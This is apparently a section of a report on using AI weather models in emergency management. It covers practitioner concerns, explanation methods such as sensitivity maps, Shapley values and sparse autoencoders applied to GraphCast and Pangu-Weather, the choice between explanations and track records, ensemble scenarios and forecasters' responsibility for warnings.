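Recent studies of emergency managers cover AI in general. For *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, Greenberg and Anderson (2026) held workshops and interviews between December 2025 and March 2026 with 49 people from 37 organisations, including government agencies, nonprofits and universities. Participants saw the most promise in using AI to support decisions by predicting a disaster's effects. Several thought it could compare an unfolding situation with existing plans and identify when a trigger for action had been reached.

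They also doubted the accuracy of current models and worried about losing human judgement and oversight. Some feared falling so far behind that they could not understand or challenge actions others took based on AI. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study based on other workshops, found similar caution about transparency, bias and "black box" systems.

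Local agencies have little capacity to investigate a model themselves. Greenberg and Anderson cite figures showing that more than half have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, write that emergency managers choose products with little standardised information about how well they perform. A county with one employee is unlikely to study a weather network's internal workings during a hurricane, so forecasters will usually have to interpret any explanations before the county can use them in its decisions.

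### Tracing a forecast to its starting conditions

A sensitivity map shows which features of the starting weather have the most influence on a forecast. The researcher chooses one result, J, such as the wind at a town in 36 hours, and calculates how much J would change if each starting value changed slightly. For small changes,

change in J ≈ sum over all starting values of (sensitivity × change in that value).

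Physics-based models need specially written software, called an adjoint model, for this calculation. Neural networks can do it with the same procedure that adjusts their weights during training.

A sensitivity map can also show which errors in the starting state add most to the uncertainty in the forecast. Suppose moving the storm 10 km east at the start raises the forecast wind at the town by 4 knots, and warming the sea by 1°C raises it by 2 knots. If the typical errors are 30 km and 0.5°C, they contribute 12 knots and 1 knot of uncertainty. Independent errors combine as √(12² + 1²), which is about 12 knots. Measuring the storm's position more accurately would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than improving the sea temperature measurement.

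In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Xynthia, a storm that flooded parts of France's Atlantic coast in 2010. They compared an AI model with a physics-based model and found that both were sensitive to broadly the same features of the starting state. This is evidence that the AI model had not simply memorised weather maps. But the comparison covered only one storm, and two models can respond to the same features and still make the same mistake.

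Vonich and Hakim (2024) used sensitivities to correct GraphCast's forecast of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave after the event. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast matched what had happened as closely as possible. The ten-day error in the region fell by more than 90%. Pangu-Weather's forecast also improved greatly when it started from the adjusted conditions, so the original error probably came mostly from the starting conditions rather than from GraphCast itself. Forecasters can't make this correction in real time because it requires knowing the outcome.

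Sensitivity maps can also miss the danger that matters most to an official. In the earlier example where the steering currents divide, suppose the best estimate puts the storm 40 km east of the dividing line, on course for town B. Moving it by 1 km barely changes the forecast, so the map shows little sensitivity to position. But if the storm is actually 50 km farther west, it will head for town A.

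Other methods divide a prediction into contributions from each input. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) proposes one based on Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a tool gives a 10% chance of severe weather without information about wind shear or instability. Adding shear alone raises the chance to 20%, adding instability alone raises it to 15%, and adding both raises it to 40%. Shear therefore adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, for an average of 17.5, while instability adds 5 or 20, for an average of 12.5.

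Shear adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. Instability adds 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 12.5. The two values add up to the 30-point rise from 10% to 40%. They would still add up to 30 if the true chance were 20%, because the method explains the tool's output and doesn't compare it with the weather.

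### Testing a network's physical responses

Researchers can also disturb the atmosphere in a model and check whether it reacts as the real one would. Hakim and Masanam (2024) did this with Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They started from average seasonal conditions, which look like no single day in the training data, and ran four experiments:

- Steady heating in the tropics produced the expected winds nearby and large waves that spread towards the poles.
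- A disturbance on the winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into realistic cyclones with fronts.
- After a change to the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface alone, the winds came into balance with it in about six hours.
- An area of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic became a hurricane, but only if it started at least about 4 hPa deep. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, no hurricane formed.

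The last result is the most relevant here because real hurricanes draw their energy from moist air, a dependence that Pangu-Weather had evidently learned. Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model had encoded realistic physics in all four experiments.

Yet the same model made Typhoon Doksuri far too weak, so passing a physical test doesn't guarantee a good forecast of a violent storm. Failing a test doesn't rule out useful skill either, since the model forecasts everyday weather well despite failing the butterfly-effect test. Forecasters can use the tests to identify types of situations in which to distrust a model, but not to determine whether a particular forecast is bad. For example, if a model produced hurricanes in dry air, forecasters would have reason to doubt it whenever dry air approached a storm.

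### Looking for features inside the network

Another approach examines the numbers that pass between a network's layers. These numbers may be hard to interpret individually, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild them from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then look at the weather that activates each feature.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied this method to GraphCast in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. They found features that corresponded to tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), sea ice, and the daily and seasonal cycles. To check that GraphCast used the cyclone feature, they changed the feature's strength during a forecast, and the predicted hurricane changed in a physically consistent way. This is stronger evidence than a match between a feature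 and a weather map, which could be a coincidence.

Forecasters might eventually use such features to spot unreliable predictions. If the cyclone feature responded no more strongly to an exceptionally violent hurricane than to an ordinary one, they would have a reason to distrust the predicted strength. This use is speculative, and the feature might respond normally while the error arose elsewhere in the network.

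To test an explanation method directly, researchers could ask experts to rate each explanation as plausible or implausible before the outcome is known, then compare the forecast errors in the two groups. If the average track error were 60 nautical miles in both, the explanations would not have helped the experts anticipate failures. The studies of Xynthia, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast aimed instead to find out what the networks had learned.

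### Reasons or a long record

Some researchers and officials argue that forecasters must be able to say why an AI model produced its result. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* argues that testing can't cover every way a complex system may fail. It concludes that human forecasters should stay involved and that they need explanations in terms they understand. Discussing hurricanes in the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett said that AI systems change so quickly that users must constantly work to understand why the systems produce their results.

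Lower public confidence in AI forecasts adds to the pressure for explanations. According to Meteorological Technology International, in a Met Office study of the UK public, about 78% of people considered physics-based models accurate for daily and severe weather, compared with about 45% for AI forecasts. An official who orders an evacuation based on an AI forecast may face more doubt than one who cites a familiar model, even if the AI forecast is better.

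The opposing view is that a long record of good forecasts matters more. Physics-based models are opaque to most people who rely on them. A county official, for example, can't check the formulas that represent clouds in the GFS. Some forecasters in Wirz and colleagues' study cared little how developers had built a tool and wanted to know how well its predictions matched what happened. Edward Pope, who led the Met Office study, also called for weather services to show the value of new methods clearly, which they can do by publishing results.

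For ordinary storms, a model's track record is a better guide than explanations, because it directly measures what officials need to know. The record is weakest for the most violent storms, because there are so few of them. Explanations would be most valuable for those storms, but whether they can predict failures there is also untested.

A forecaster can publicly justify a forecast without explaining a neural network or producing a sensitivity map. Papin did so before Hurricane Isaias, when he named the guidance he had followed and cited its record that year. A county official could justify an evacuation order in the same way by publishing the probability of flooding, the threshold in the county's plan and the record of similar forecasts.

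### Explaining the uncertainty

Forecasters can explain the uncertainty in an ensemble forecast by sorting its members into a few scenarios and finding the weather feature that separates them. The result explains why the members differ, and officials can use it without knowing how the model works. An explanation of the network, by contrast, accounts for a single forecast.

Suppose a hurricane goes to Mississippi in 30 of 50 ensemble members and to the Florida Panhandle in the other 20. Twelve hours into the forecast, the two groups also differ in the strength of a high-pressure area northeast of the storm. The height of the 500 hPa surface there averages 5,880 metres in the Mississippi group and 5,865 metres in the Panhandle group, with a standard deviation of 6 metres in each.

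Forecasters can now tell officials what to watch for. If a weather balloon measures 5,866 metres at that hour, and the heights in each group follow a bell curve, the reading is about 15 times as likely in the Panhandle scenario. The chance of a Panhandle landfall rises from 40% to

(20 × 15) / (20 × 15 + 30 × 1) = 91%.

This also helps officials decide whether to wait. A Panhandle county that can delay its order until after the balloon reading may avoid a needless evacuation. If its clearance time requires an earlier order, it has to act on the 40%.

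Some emergency managers already plan with scenarios. At least one Florida county prepares for each storm to follow the forecast track, move left of it or move right of it. Scenarios from an ensemble could replace the left and right versions with specific paths and give the odds of each.

Sorting software will divide an ensemble into groups even if its members are evenly spread, so the scenarios may have no physical meaning. If researchers compare the groups at 1,000 independent locations, about 50 will show a difference by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Forecasters can guard against both problems by checking whether the same feature separates the members of another ensemble, and whether it could plausibly steer the storm.

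A poorly calibrated ensemble also gives unreliable odds. Before Isaias, most of the disagreement was between physics-based and AI models, so sorting all their members together would mainly have separated the two kinds of model.

### Who is responsible for a warning

Wirz and colleagues describe U.S. National Weather Service forecasters as the sole authority for issuing watches and warnings. County and state officials then decide whether to order an evacuation. Developers such as Google DeepMind supply guidance, but a forecaster at the National Hurricane Center issues the official forecast.

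The Center's published account of its approach to AI mostly describes its practice. Hogsett said that the Center tested the tools thoroughly with its partners before using them in operational decisions. He answered "a resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI would replace human hurricane forecasters, and warned that lives and property would be at greater risk without experts to evaluate the tools. He expected that in a few years there would be a fuller explanation of why the models produce their results. The account includes no rule for how long a track record a model needs before it can influence a warning, or for when a forecaster should overrule it.

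Keeping a person in charge protects the public only if that person has the time and grounds to disagree with the model. Cains and colleagues found that forecasters were already overloaded with information. If one model is usually the most accurate, a busy forecaster may follow it even in the rare case where it is badly wrong. A short list of dangerous situations in which the model is known to fail would help, because forecasters could check the list instead of trying to interpret the network.

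Greenberg and Anderson offer emergency managers voluntary guidance, including principles for adopting AI and questions to ask about a product. They list strong leadership and accountability among the conditions for success. The guidance is not specific to weather models or evacuation orders.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology expects to rely increasingly on verification to decide which parts of forecasting to automate. But *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (2024) reports that the Bureau's Jive system has mostly evaluated everyday public forecasts, with heatwave warnings as an exception. The Bureau wants to compare meteorologists' warnings with future automated ones, and one of the main difficulties is finding suitable observations to judge them against.
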